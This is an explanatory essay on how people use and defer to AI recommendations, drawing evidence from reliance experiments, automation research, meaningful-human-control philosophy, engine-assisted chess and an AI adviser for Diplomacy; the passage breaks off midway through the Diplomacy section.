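# AI Advice and the Human Final Decision: Evidence from Games, Medicine, Courts, War and Everyday Use

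## What it means for a person to keep the final decision

An AI decision-support system produces a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a ranking of job applicants, and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, police forces and armies use such systems. People who build or regulate them often speak of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act or approve before the machine's output takes effect. They hope this person will catch the machine's errors and answer for any that get through. Both hopes depend on what the person does with the recommendation, which engineers, psychologists and philosophers were studying well before the current generation of AI.

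*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a version of a hypothetical case from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel executive, signs off on every hiring decision at a company, which buys a system to help him screen applications. The system recommends rejecting an applicant named April, and Herbert rejects her. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, it gives no grounds for its recommendations, and Herbert has good reason to think it is unbiased.

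Herbert had formal authority, which is the recognised right to accept, change or reject a recommendation. Effective control means having the time, information, skill and freedom to reject a recommendation when it is wrong, and doing so. Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination, because Herbert had no way of knowing about it. Kozlovski adds that Herbert cannot explain the rejection either, and has in effect become a messenger for the system's verdict. Herbert could perhaps have read April's application, but it matters whether Herbert had an hour or ten seconds to do so, and whether anyone at the company ever rejects what the system recommends. Effective control takes some care to measure because it shows only in behaviour, whereas formal authority can be read from an organisation chart.

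### How far advice moves people

Psychologists study advice with what they call the judge-advisor experiment. A participant answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer to the same question, and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a photograph shows 200 people, sees advice of 300, and settles on 260. They moved 60 toward the advice, out of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice and can be extreme when the two are close, so researchers usually cap it.

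Giving advice a low weight can be correct. If the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and unbiased, the weight on the advice that minimises the expected squared error is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. A person who is as accurate as the adviser should therefore give the advice a weight of 0.5, and a person whose error variance is four times the adviser's should give it a weight of 0.8.

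Averages of this measure can mislead. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found behaviour closer to the second kind. They recruited more than 1,100 online workers for tasks such as dating a painting, naming the city in a photograph or spotting sarcasm in a Reddit post. Participants marked their confidence on a sliding scale before and after seeing advice. Everyone received the same advice, the averaged answers of about 50 earlier participants, but one group saw it beside an icon of a computer and the other beside an icon of a person. Depending on the task, people moved their answer noticeably in only 34% to 54.5% of responses. When they did move, they used "human" and "AI" advice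 in much the same way. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe two steps, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and then how much to use it.

The label mainly affected the first step, whether people changed their answers at all, and its effect depended on the task. With paintings, where two thirds of participants expected an AI to beat the average person, more people changed their answers when they saw the computer icon. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points with that icon and by 7.1 points with the human icon. With sarcasm, where 80% expected people to do better, more people changed their answers when they saw the human icon.

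Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported that people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. Watching the algorithm made people more averse to it, even when they saw it outperform the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in the human after the same mistake. Algorithm aversion has since become the general name for rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Giving people a little formal authority can therefore make them more willing to rely on the machine.

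In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people estimating quantities from an image or forecasting the popularity of songs followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as a person with the final decision usually must. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

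The two sets of findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while much of the evidence of appreciation involved a choice between two outside advisers. Neither set of findings shows that people in general trust machines or that they don't.

### A hundred decisions

Many real decisions are yes-or-no choices, which call for counting cases instead of calculating the weight of advice. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer judges 100 such cases, writing down an answer to each before seeing the AI's answer and making the final decision. The reviewer's first answers are right in 70 cases and the AI's in 80. When the two agree, the reviewer keeps that answer.

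| Before the advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 94 |

Together, the reviewer and the AI score 82, compared with 70 for the reviewer alone and 80 for the AI alone. This is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI do better together than the better of the two does alone. Some papers call this synergy, and pooled laboratory results fall short of it on average. Here the pair does only two points better than the AI alone. A reviewer who always knew which of two conflicting answers to believe would have scored 90. The last ten cases are out of reach because neither the reviewer nor the AI proposed the right answer.

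The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation for whatever reason, is 94%. The switch rate is the share of the 30 cases with differing first answers in which the reviewer switched to the AI's answer. The reviewer did so in 24 of them, or 80%. (Some studies divide by all decisions instead, which would give 24%.) The other six are overrides, final decisions that differ from the recommendation, and four of them were right.

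Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Under-reliance was rare here. The AI was right 80 times, and the reviewer rejected its answer in two of those cases. The rate of over-reliance depends on which cases are counted. The AI was wrong 20 times, and the reviewer ended with its answer in 16 of those cases, or 80%. But in ten of the 16, the reviewer had already made the same mistake unaided. Among only the cases where the reviewer began with the right answer, the rate was 60%.

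Researchers still dispute which method to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took the broader view and ten took the narrower one. The narrower view has two measures of its own. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after right advice, here 18 of 20. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that a person keeps against wrong advice, here 4 of 10. The narrower count seems better for measuring how the advice affected the reviewer. The broader one is better for measuring how many of the machine's errors get past the human check, which is usually what a hospital or a court wants to know.

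The reviewer exercised some judgement, adopting the AI's answer in 90% of the disagreements where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. Someone who switched at random in 80% of disagreements would adopt right and wrong answers at the same rate, and could expect a score of 78. The reviewer scored four points higher by telling good advice from bad.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

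Most organisations record only what the system recommended and what the person decided, not the person's first answer. Such a record for this reviewer would show that 94 of 100 decisions matched the recommendation.

In a series of yes-or-no cases, the final score equals the AI's score, plus the number of right overrides, minus the number of wrong ones. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrides it six times, the final score can range from 74, if all six overrides are wrong, to 86, if all six are right. A reviewer who read nothing and overrode the AI in six random cases would also agree with it 94% of the time, and could expect a score of about 76.

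Learning the right answers afterwards would reveal that the reviewer scored 82, but not how the 94 matches with the AI came about. In the example, the reviewer had already reached 70 of the matching answers before seeing any advice, and switched to the AI's answer in the other 24 cases. A different reviewer might have reached all 94 answers unaided, in which case the AI had no influence, and another might have copied them. Raees and Papangelis likewise object that agreement does not separate people who recognise good advice from people whose opinions happen to overlap with the machine's. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag, will produce high agreement, and so will a good machine working with a good reviewer.

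Recording a person's first answer before showing the advice avoids much of this, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did so. But a person who must commit to an answer has to think about the case, and researchers deliberately use this requirement as a form of "cognitive forcing", an interface design that makes people think before taking advice. Reviewers may therefore look more careful in such an experiment than they are in an office where the recommendation arrives with the file.

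The alternative is to vary the advice at random. Researchers show some reviewers a "yes" on a given case and others a "no", then compare the share who finally say yes in each group. The difference is 100 percentage points if everyone copies the machine and zero if everyone ignores it. Reviewers don't need to give an answer before seeing the advice, because chance alone decided who saw which advice. To find out whether people also distinguish right advice from wrong, researchers compare their responses to each. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a mild version, shifting the advice in half of the cases by a fifth of the scale, towards the right answer or away from it. The drawback is that such tests mostly use old or invented cases, because nobody should give deliberately wrong advice about a live patient.

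### Practice, and the loss of it

Even a reviewer with unlimited time and freedom needs skill to reject bad advice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation tends to destroy the human skill it relies on. The paper was about process plants and flight decks, where a computer handled normal operation and an operator stood by in case of trouble.

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate, including abnormal and difficult ones. Manual skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators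 also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it, but an operator called in by an alarm has no chance to do so. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge also doubted that the operator could watch for errors. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them log the readings does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator. Even an attentive operator cannot check such a computer's decisions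 in real time, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Some of this applies poorly to advice on separate cases. An operator with a failing reactor may have seconds, while Herbert has an afternoon, and Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The point about practice does apply, and Bainbridge herself extended it to advice, arguing that an operator who follows a computer's instructions gets no practice in thinking. The problem also grows as machines improve. If an AI errs once in a thousand cases, a reviewer may approve 999 sound recommendations before reaching the one to reject, which will probably be an unusual case.

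Bainbridge's costly remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift, regular simulator training, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even where that is less efficient. On this view, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on human training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies from three domains and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies persisted.

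### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers think control depends on more than the time, information and skill of the person who signs. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it without agreeing on what it meant. Legal tests of human review now raise a similar problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered the most influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They first argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps cause what follows, but may lack the information or options to influence it meaningfully.

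Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "the process" to include machines, operators and the institutions around them, and derive two necessary conditions.

One of these, which they call tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system does this depends on what it would do if things were different. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies with great success, apparently by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were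 right. Herbert's system fails in the same way, because its recommendation might well have been different if April had been white with the same qualifications. The random variation of advice described above is a closely related test of whether the final decision would have changed if the recommendation had been wrong.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the commanders alone are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The condition is not met, because no single person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its effects.

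The person in control need not be the operator, because a system can track the reasons of designers or legislators, and responsibility can trace back to them, without anyone approving each output. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it and fully culpable.

Kozlovski has raised a basic objection to this account. Tracking seems to assume that weighing the relevant reasons will produce an answer, but often it does not. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and settle the choice with a coin toss. If a career-advice system recommends law, the reasons do not explain why it chose law over music, so it is unclear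 what the system is supposed to have tracked. The example also creates a problem for tracing. A common way to let people answer for a machine's recommendation is to show them its reasons, but here the reasons explain only why both careers were acceptable, not why the system chose one of them.

The objection does not justify pressing the button by reflex, and it has little force where a right answer exists, as with the wolf and the husky. It is much stronger for hiring, where two applicants can be good in ways that no common scale captures. A system that gives a single ranking hides the fact that the reasons do not settle the choice between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, holds that in such choices people can commit themselves to one option and thereby give themselves a reason for it. If Chang is right, having a person choose matters most in these decisions.

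Measures of reliance also work worst for these decisions. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, so the term doesn't apply where neither option is wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed these measures mostly on tasks with a fixed right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. For such output, one can still measure how much the advice changed people's decisions, but not whether they should have changed them.

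## Chess players with computer engines

The measures of reliance work much better in chess than in hiring. Every position has a result under perfect play, so in principle each move either preserves that result or worsens it, and every game ends in a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw or 0 for a loss. People have also played with machine advice for almost three decades. A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations and evaluates each candidate move, usually in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. Consulting one during a game is normally cheating, but a few kinds of competition allow it. In those competitions, the engine supplies a ranked list of moves and a person chooses what to play.

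### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He responded by inventing advanced chess, in which both players consult an engine during the game. In the first match, at León in Spain in June 1998, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. They tied 3–3. Kasparov later recalled beating Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, and thought the engine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

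The match could not show whether a grandmaster with an engine was stronger than the engine alone, because no engine played alone. Freestyle chess came closer to testing this. Anyone could enter these online tournaments, alone or in a team, with any computer and any form of consultation. Grandmasters entered the 2005 tournament, but two American amateurs running three computers at once won it. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong machine alone and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Players called these human–computer teams centaurs, and an AI adviser for the board game Diplomacy was later named after a centaur.

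The 2005 result is thin evidence that humans will remain useful as machines improve, though people still cite it for that. One team won one tournament, and Kasparov identified its process as the cause afterwards. Testing his claim would require changing only the process and keeping the same players and computers. An entry using Hydra, a chess supercomputer, won the next tournament in the series. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that year that a centaur with the right operator could still beat the top machines. If the 2005 amateurs and their computers really were better than any engine of the day, they had achieved complementarity, but it seems not to have lasted in chess. Psychologists have since looked for it in many other tasks.

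### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is slower and has better records. Players used to mail their moves on postcards and now mostly enter them on a website, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any engine. In the 32nd world championship final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, each player had 50 days for every ten moves. Each of the 17 players played every other player once, for a total of 136 games.

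These players have complete formal authority over their moves and nearly everything else that effective control requires. They have days to think and can query the engine as often as they like. Many know chess very well, and no employer will ask why they rejected the engine's recommendation.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, described working with an engine. Morrow plays out the engine's suggested plans, judges the resulting positions, goes back for alternatives, and makes the engine examine moves it had not proposed. To avoid missing a whole class of move, Morrow uses a notepad with separate headings for pawn moves, knight moves and so on. Morrow said that the move with the highest evaluation is not always the best, and that players who copy the engine could reach a fairly decent rating but not the top.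 Morrow admitted to doing this when playing too many games at once.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), by Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final, gives two examples of what a person could once add to an engine's analysis. In one, a game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, Edwards reached a position where an opening book recommended castling. Engines of the time rated that move highly because it leaves White a pawn ahead. But the resulting ending is a draw, since Black can set up a blockade that White cannot break. Edwards instead played a rook move that led towards a different ending, which White could win. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find, and Black resigned 56 moves later.

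In the other game, from 2017, Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, with a bishop move prepared before play began. The move appears to lose a piece, both at first glance and in a shallow search, but a few moves later it becomes clear that White is winning. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". In decision support, the machine usually proposes and a person checks. Here the person proposed a move that was missing from the engine's list, and the engine checked it, a task Bainbridge thought people do badly.

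Older engines relied on very fast search and hand-written evaluation rules. Newer ones, such as Leela and recent versions of Stockfish, evaluate positions with neural networks trained on large numbers of examples. When Edwards ran his favorite old games through the newer engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. His opponents had evidently not exploited those errors, but opponents with the new engines would. This explains why research stopped helping, and why a player who is as inventive as before can still win less often. A surprise move wins only if the opponent misjudges it, and opponents now have a strong engine, a database of Edwards's past games, and tables that give perfect play for any position with up to seven pieces.

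Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Championship with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reported that four players finished level on nine points, and a tie-break separated them. By contrast, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in 1968 with 14 points out of 16, according to Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*. The 32nd final was even less open than its few decisive games suggest. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a breakdown on Chess.com, lists 17 decisive games, and one player lost 13 of them. Without that player's games, 116 of the remaining 120 were draws.

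The share of draws had long been rising. The figures below for the first 32 finals come from a tally by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The tally omits a few early games whose records are lost. The figures for the 33rd final come from the federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

| Final | Years | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
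| 5th | 1965–68 | 49 of 132 | 37% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 43 of 120 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 71 of 105 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 90 of 120 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 126 of 136 | 93% |

All ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, whose opponents received the points. Every other game was drawn, and ten players shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that, as of August 2026, 54% of the games in the 15-player 34th final had finished, all as draws.

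Neural networks cannot fully explain the high draw rate. Edwards wrote in 2023 that they had taken over in the previous two years, but 93% of the games in the 30th final, which ended in 2019, were drawn. Ordinary engines had already removed most of the chances to win at this level, and neural networks seem to have removed the rest.

In *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2023), Edwards says people keep one advantage over machines, which is that they are far better at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. He cites his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final to demonstrate this. Edwards spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to make Black push a particular pawn. His next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried another route, and the game was drawn on move 119.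 Engines may have been unable to devise his plan, but a drawn game is weak evidence that such plans still win.

### What the draws prove

These results do not necessarily mean that the players simply obey their engines. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, joked on a computer-chess forum that the draws were no wonder with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. Another member, Uri Blass, disagreed, assuming that all the finalists check their intended moves with Stockfish but saying it would be surprising if they played only its suggestions. Blass's reason was that a game offers many ways to draw with moves that the engine neither suggests nor rates as mistakes.

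Blass is right about what follows from a draw. If an engine rates five moves in a level position at 0.00, a player who always copies the top move and one who always picks the fifth will both draw. Their rates of agreement with the engine's top choice are 100% and zero, but their tournament results are the same. Edwards claims to choose between such moves. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he writes that when several moves have nearly equal evaluations, "humans would be daft to accept arbitrarily the top choice", and recommends studying grandmaster games with the same pawn structure instead. To measure how often finalists depart from their engines, a researcher would need the list each player saw for each position, since players run different programs for different lengths of time.

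The player also chooses which positions the engine analyses. *A Top Corrspondence Player Reveals His Secrets* (2025), a blog post summarising an interview with Edwards, reports his advice to spend time on games where the evaluation is favourable, searching dozens of lines for an improvement, and none on positions at 0.00. A player who does this can influence a game considerably without ever rejecting the engine's final recommendation.

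The draws do show that finalists have very little room to improve on the engine. No move can force a win from a level position, so a good departure from the engine's choice helps only if the opponent then errs, and the opponent has an engine too. A bad departure can lose half a point at once. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one anonymous user pointed to a qualifying game that Black lost by recapturing with the wrong piece, a blunder that even a weak engine spots almost instantly. The user blamed a human for doubting the engine, but the cause could equally have been a slip in entering the move. Another participant said that human steering is still essential in the opening.

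A user in the same discussion suggested a good way to settle the matter, which is to enter ICCF events, give Stockfish three minutes a move, play whatever it recommends, and see whether every game is drawn. The user knew of nobody willing to try it. Without such a comparison, nobody can say exactly how much the finalists contribute. They have the time, skill and freedom to reject bad advice, but the advice is so rarely bad enough to lose a game that their games hardly ever test whether they would reject it.

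The federation has had trouble keeping its top event going. Tani could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, so it has 15, and the 35th has been delayed until 2027. According to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, the rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea lacked majority support. The federation did agree to an unrated trial in which games begin from unbalanced positions, so that one player starts with an advantage and the other has to defend.

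### Advice for a player who must continue alone

Correspondence players can safely choose a move that requires perfect play afterwards, because they can consult the engine again on the next move. Most people who take advice have to handle what follows without further help.

An engine's evaluation assumes a sequence of best moves by both sides. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard such sequences are to follow. In the model, a player choosing between the best and second-best moves finds the best one with probability

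1 / (1 + e^(−g/r))

where g is the gap between the two evaluations and r is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice, both in hundredths of a pawn. Barthelemy set r at 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. If the gap is half a pawn at every step, a beginner finds the best move 62% of the time and an expert more than 99%. Over eight successive half-moves (four by each side, since a player must foresee the replies too), the beginner has about a 2% chance of getting the whole sequence right, and the expert about 95%.

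Barthelemy applied the model to some 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners and intermediate players, the sequences of moves behind the evaluations were often too demanding, even when one side was well ahead. For experts, the difficulty was mostly in positions that were close to level. The model represents beginners by a setting in its formula, which was applied to games between elite players. The measure is also harsh, because choosing the second-best move does little harm when it is nearly as good as the best. Still, the results explain how an evaluation can be correct but of little use to the person reading it.

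Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turned this problem into a rule for giving advice. The adviser should recommend the move with the best expected result when this particular player makes the moves that follow. Their rule needs two quantities. V(s) is the score the player can expect from position s when playing unaided. Q(s, a) is the score the player can expect if move a appears on the board in position s and the player then continues unaided. The value of the advice is the difference:

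gain = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) already accounts for what the player would do without help, so it equals the average of Q over the moves the player might choose, weighted by the probability of each. Here is an invented example with three possible moves.

| Move | Chance that the player chooses it unaided | Score if both sides then play perfectly | Q: expected score if this player continues | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
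| Sacrifice a knight | 20% | 1 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Exchange queens | 30% | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.17 |
| Retreat a bishop | 50% | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

The player's expected score from this position, V(s), is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.48. A strong engine recommends the knight sacrifice, which wins by force but requires five difficult moves in a row. This player finds them all only 30% of the time and otherwise loses, so the sacrifice has an expected score of 0.30, which is 0.18 below V(s). The queen exchange only draws with perfect play, but it leads to a simple position that the player handles better than a typical opponent of the same strength. Its expected score is 0.65, which is 0.17 above V(s).

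In a series of linked decisions, whether advice is right depends partly on who makes the later ones. If an engine recommends sacrificing a knight, it is sensible for a player to refuse if they know they would probably mishandle the attack that follows. An observer who scored the player's decisions against the engine's first choice would still count that refusal as under-reliance.

To use the rule, the adviser needs a model of how people play. The best-known is Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020. Maia was trained on a large collection of human games to predict the move that a person of a given skill level would make, whereas an ordinary engine looks for the strongest move. Later versions model the habits of individual players. Narayanan and colleagues used the same method to train a single model on 256 million positions from Lichess, with the player's rating, a measure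 of playing strength, as an input. The ratings ran from 400, a beginner, to 2800. The model estimates which moves a player is likely to choose and what score will follow.

They then simulated giving a single piece of advice at 500,000 positions, split equally among players rated 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. At every rating, the value-aware move did better than both Stockfish's choice and the player's actual move. Its lead over Stockfish was a little over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400, who are more likely to follow a strong move with other strong moves.

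Narayanan and colleagues also simulated whole games with repeated advice. Value-aware advice assumes that the player will continue alone, so Stockfish's moves become the better choice once help is frequent enough. Value-aware advice remained better when the adviser chose up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about one move in 20 for players rated 2400. The simulations probably favour the value-aware moves somewhat, because the model that selected them also played out the games.

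Narayanan and colleagues avoided that problem by studying people. They recruited 20 players through local chess clubs, who played 600 games in all. Detecting differences as small as those in the simulations might have taken tens of thousands of games, so they picked 100 positions where the model predicted that the value-aware move would beat both Stockfish's move and the player's usual play by at least 20 percentage points. Each participant played against the model, set to a similar strength, with about three minutes of thinking time per game. They played ten games after a value-aware move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after a human move.

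Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the value-aware move than after either alternative. Among the weakest players, its lead was more than 35 points, well above the model's prediction. Among the seven strongest players, rated 2000 to 2400, value-aware moves and Stockfish's moves did equally well, although the model had again predicted a gap of at least 20 points. The model seems to have underestimated how well good players can follow up an engine's move. These effects are large, but they come from hand-picked positions and are weak evidence of how much such advice would help in an average one.

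The recommended move had already been played when participants sat down at the board, so they never decided whether to take the advice. The study therefore has no switch rate and measures the value of the advice, not deference to it. In real use, a player might reject the queen exchange as timid, or check it with another engine, see that it gives up a winning position, and stop trusting the adviser. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that people may ignore suggestions or follow only some of them. They also leave open how such advice would affect learning. If an adviser keeps steering players away from positions they handle badly, they may never get better at them.

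### How much a few moves are worth

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help*, asked how much a cheat gains from an engine's help on only one or two moves in a game. Instead of people, two copies of Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, while a full-strength copy rated 3190 sometimes chose a move for White. Keren averaged the results over a million games for each method.

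Without help, White scored 0.51. Help on one random move made almost no difference, and help on five random moves raised the score to only 0.585. Well-timed help was much more effective. A single move raised the score to 0.656 when the helper gave it at the first position where its move was better than White's by a set margin. The best method compared the gain from helping immediately with the expected gain from waiting, and it raised the score to 0.71 with one move and 0.82 with two.

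People would probably gain less than the weakened engine from a helper's move, because they are worse at turning an advantage into a win. In positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 0.75, the engines averaged 0.81, whereas human players of similar rating on Lichess averaged 0.64. Keren subtracts the average human shortfall of 0.08 and estimates a score of roughly 0.63 for a person who receives one move. This estimate is crude because the shortfall grows with the size of the advantage, and nobody has tested it in games between people. Keren's weaker engine, like the participants in Narayanan and colleagues' study, could not refuse the help.

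Even the lower estimate is a large effect for so little intervention. In a 40-move game, White would choose 39 moves without help, and the engine's one move would raise the expected score by about an eighth of a point. Judging control by the number of moves each chose would therefore understate the engine's influence on the result.

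## Diplomacy players with an AI adviser

In the board game Diplomacy, the effect of a move depends on what other players do at the same moment, whereas a chess player who copies an engine's move knows exactly what it will do to the board. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, which serve as points. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Promises are not binding, so long-term trust can be critical, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out.

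The combat rules force players to talk to each other. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province fails unless another unit supports it, and two units that move to the same empty province "bounce" and stay where they were. Most powers start with only three units, so they need a neighbour's support to get far, but the neighbour may promise it and then attack instead.

### Cicero as player and adviser

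Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) introduced the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at a human level. According to *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than double the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then looks for orders that have a higher expected value but stay close to what people would plausibly play. This produces intended orders for Cicero and for the player it is talking to. A language model trained on more than 40,000 human games writes several messages that fit those intentions, and filters remove any that are nonsensical, inconsistent or strategically poor. Without the planning step, people could talk the system into blunders. If someone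 wrote that they were glad Cicero had agreed to leave Paris, a model that only imitated human games might leave even if it had not agreed, because in those games such messages usually follow a real agreement.

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. Cicero runs in the background as if it controlled the player's country, and Pholus shows Cicero's orders and messages to the player instead of submitting them. Pholus recalculates its advice each time the player sends a message, and the advice also depends on the orders the player has entered so far.

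Gu and colleagues ran 12 games with 41 players, covering 1,070 player turns and 117 hours of play. Some players were novices from university board-game clubs who had never played Diplomacy, and others were veterans from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. Each game had two to five people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats, and lasted about three hours. Each turn took ten minutes, and players entered their planned orders before they began to negotiate. Every turn, the software randomly gave each player no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both.

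### What players accepted

| | Suggested moves | Accepted | Suggested messages | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

Novices accepted Pholus's suggested moves about five times as often as veterans, and both groups accepted moves more often than messages. All players had full formal authority over their orders, and by these figures they rejected most of Pholus's suggestions.

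The figures probably make players look more independent than they were. A player could expect suggested moves in half of all turns, or about 535, but the table lists 3,679 suggestions, about seven for each of those turns. Since Pholus recalculated its advice after every message, many of these must have been repeats or slight revisions. A player who ignores four versions of a plan and accepts the fifth has taken the advice, but their acceptance rate is 20%. Players who talk more will also see more versions, which could account for part of the gap between veterans and novices.

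The ten-minute limit may also have lowered acceptance of the AI's advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on AI help in multi-party negotiation, slow advice may have led people under time pressure to act on their own.

Gu and colleagues also measured how far the players' orders matched the advice, whether or not anyone had accepted it:

agreement = number of orders in both the player's set and Pholus's set / number of orders in the player's set

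equivalence = 1 if the two sets are identical, and 0 if they are not

Agreement is the share of a player's orders that match the advice, while equivalence requires the whole set to match, so a player who gives two of three units the recommended orders has an agreement of 67% and an equivalence of 0. At the start of a turn, novices' orders had an average agreement of 80%, and 46% of their sets were identical to the advice. By the end of the turn, agreement had fallen to about 70% and equivalence to about 38%.

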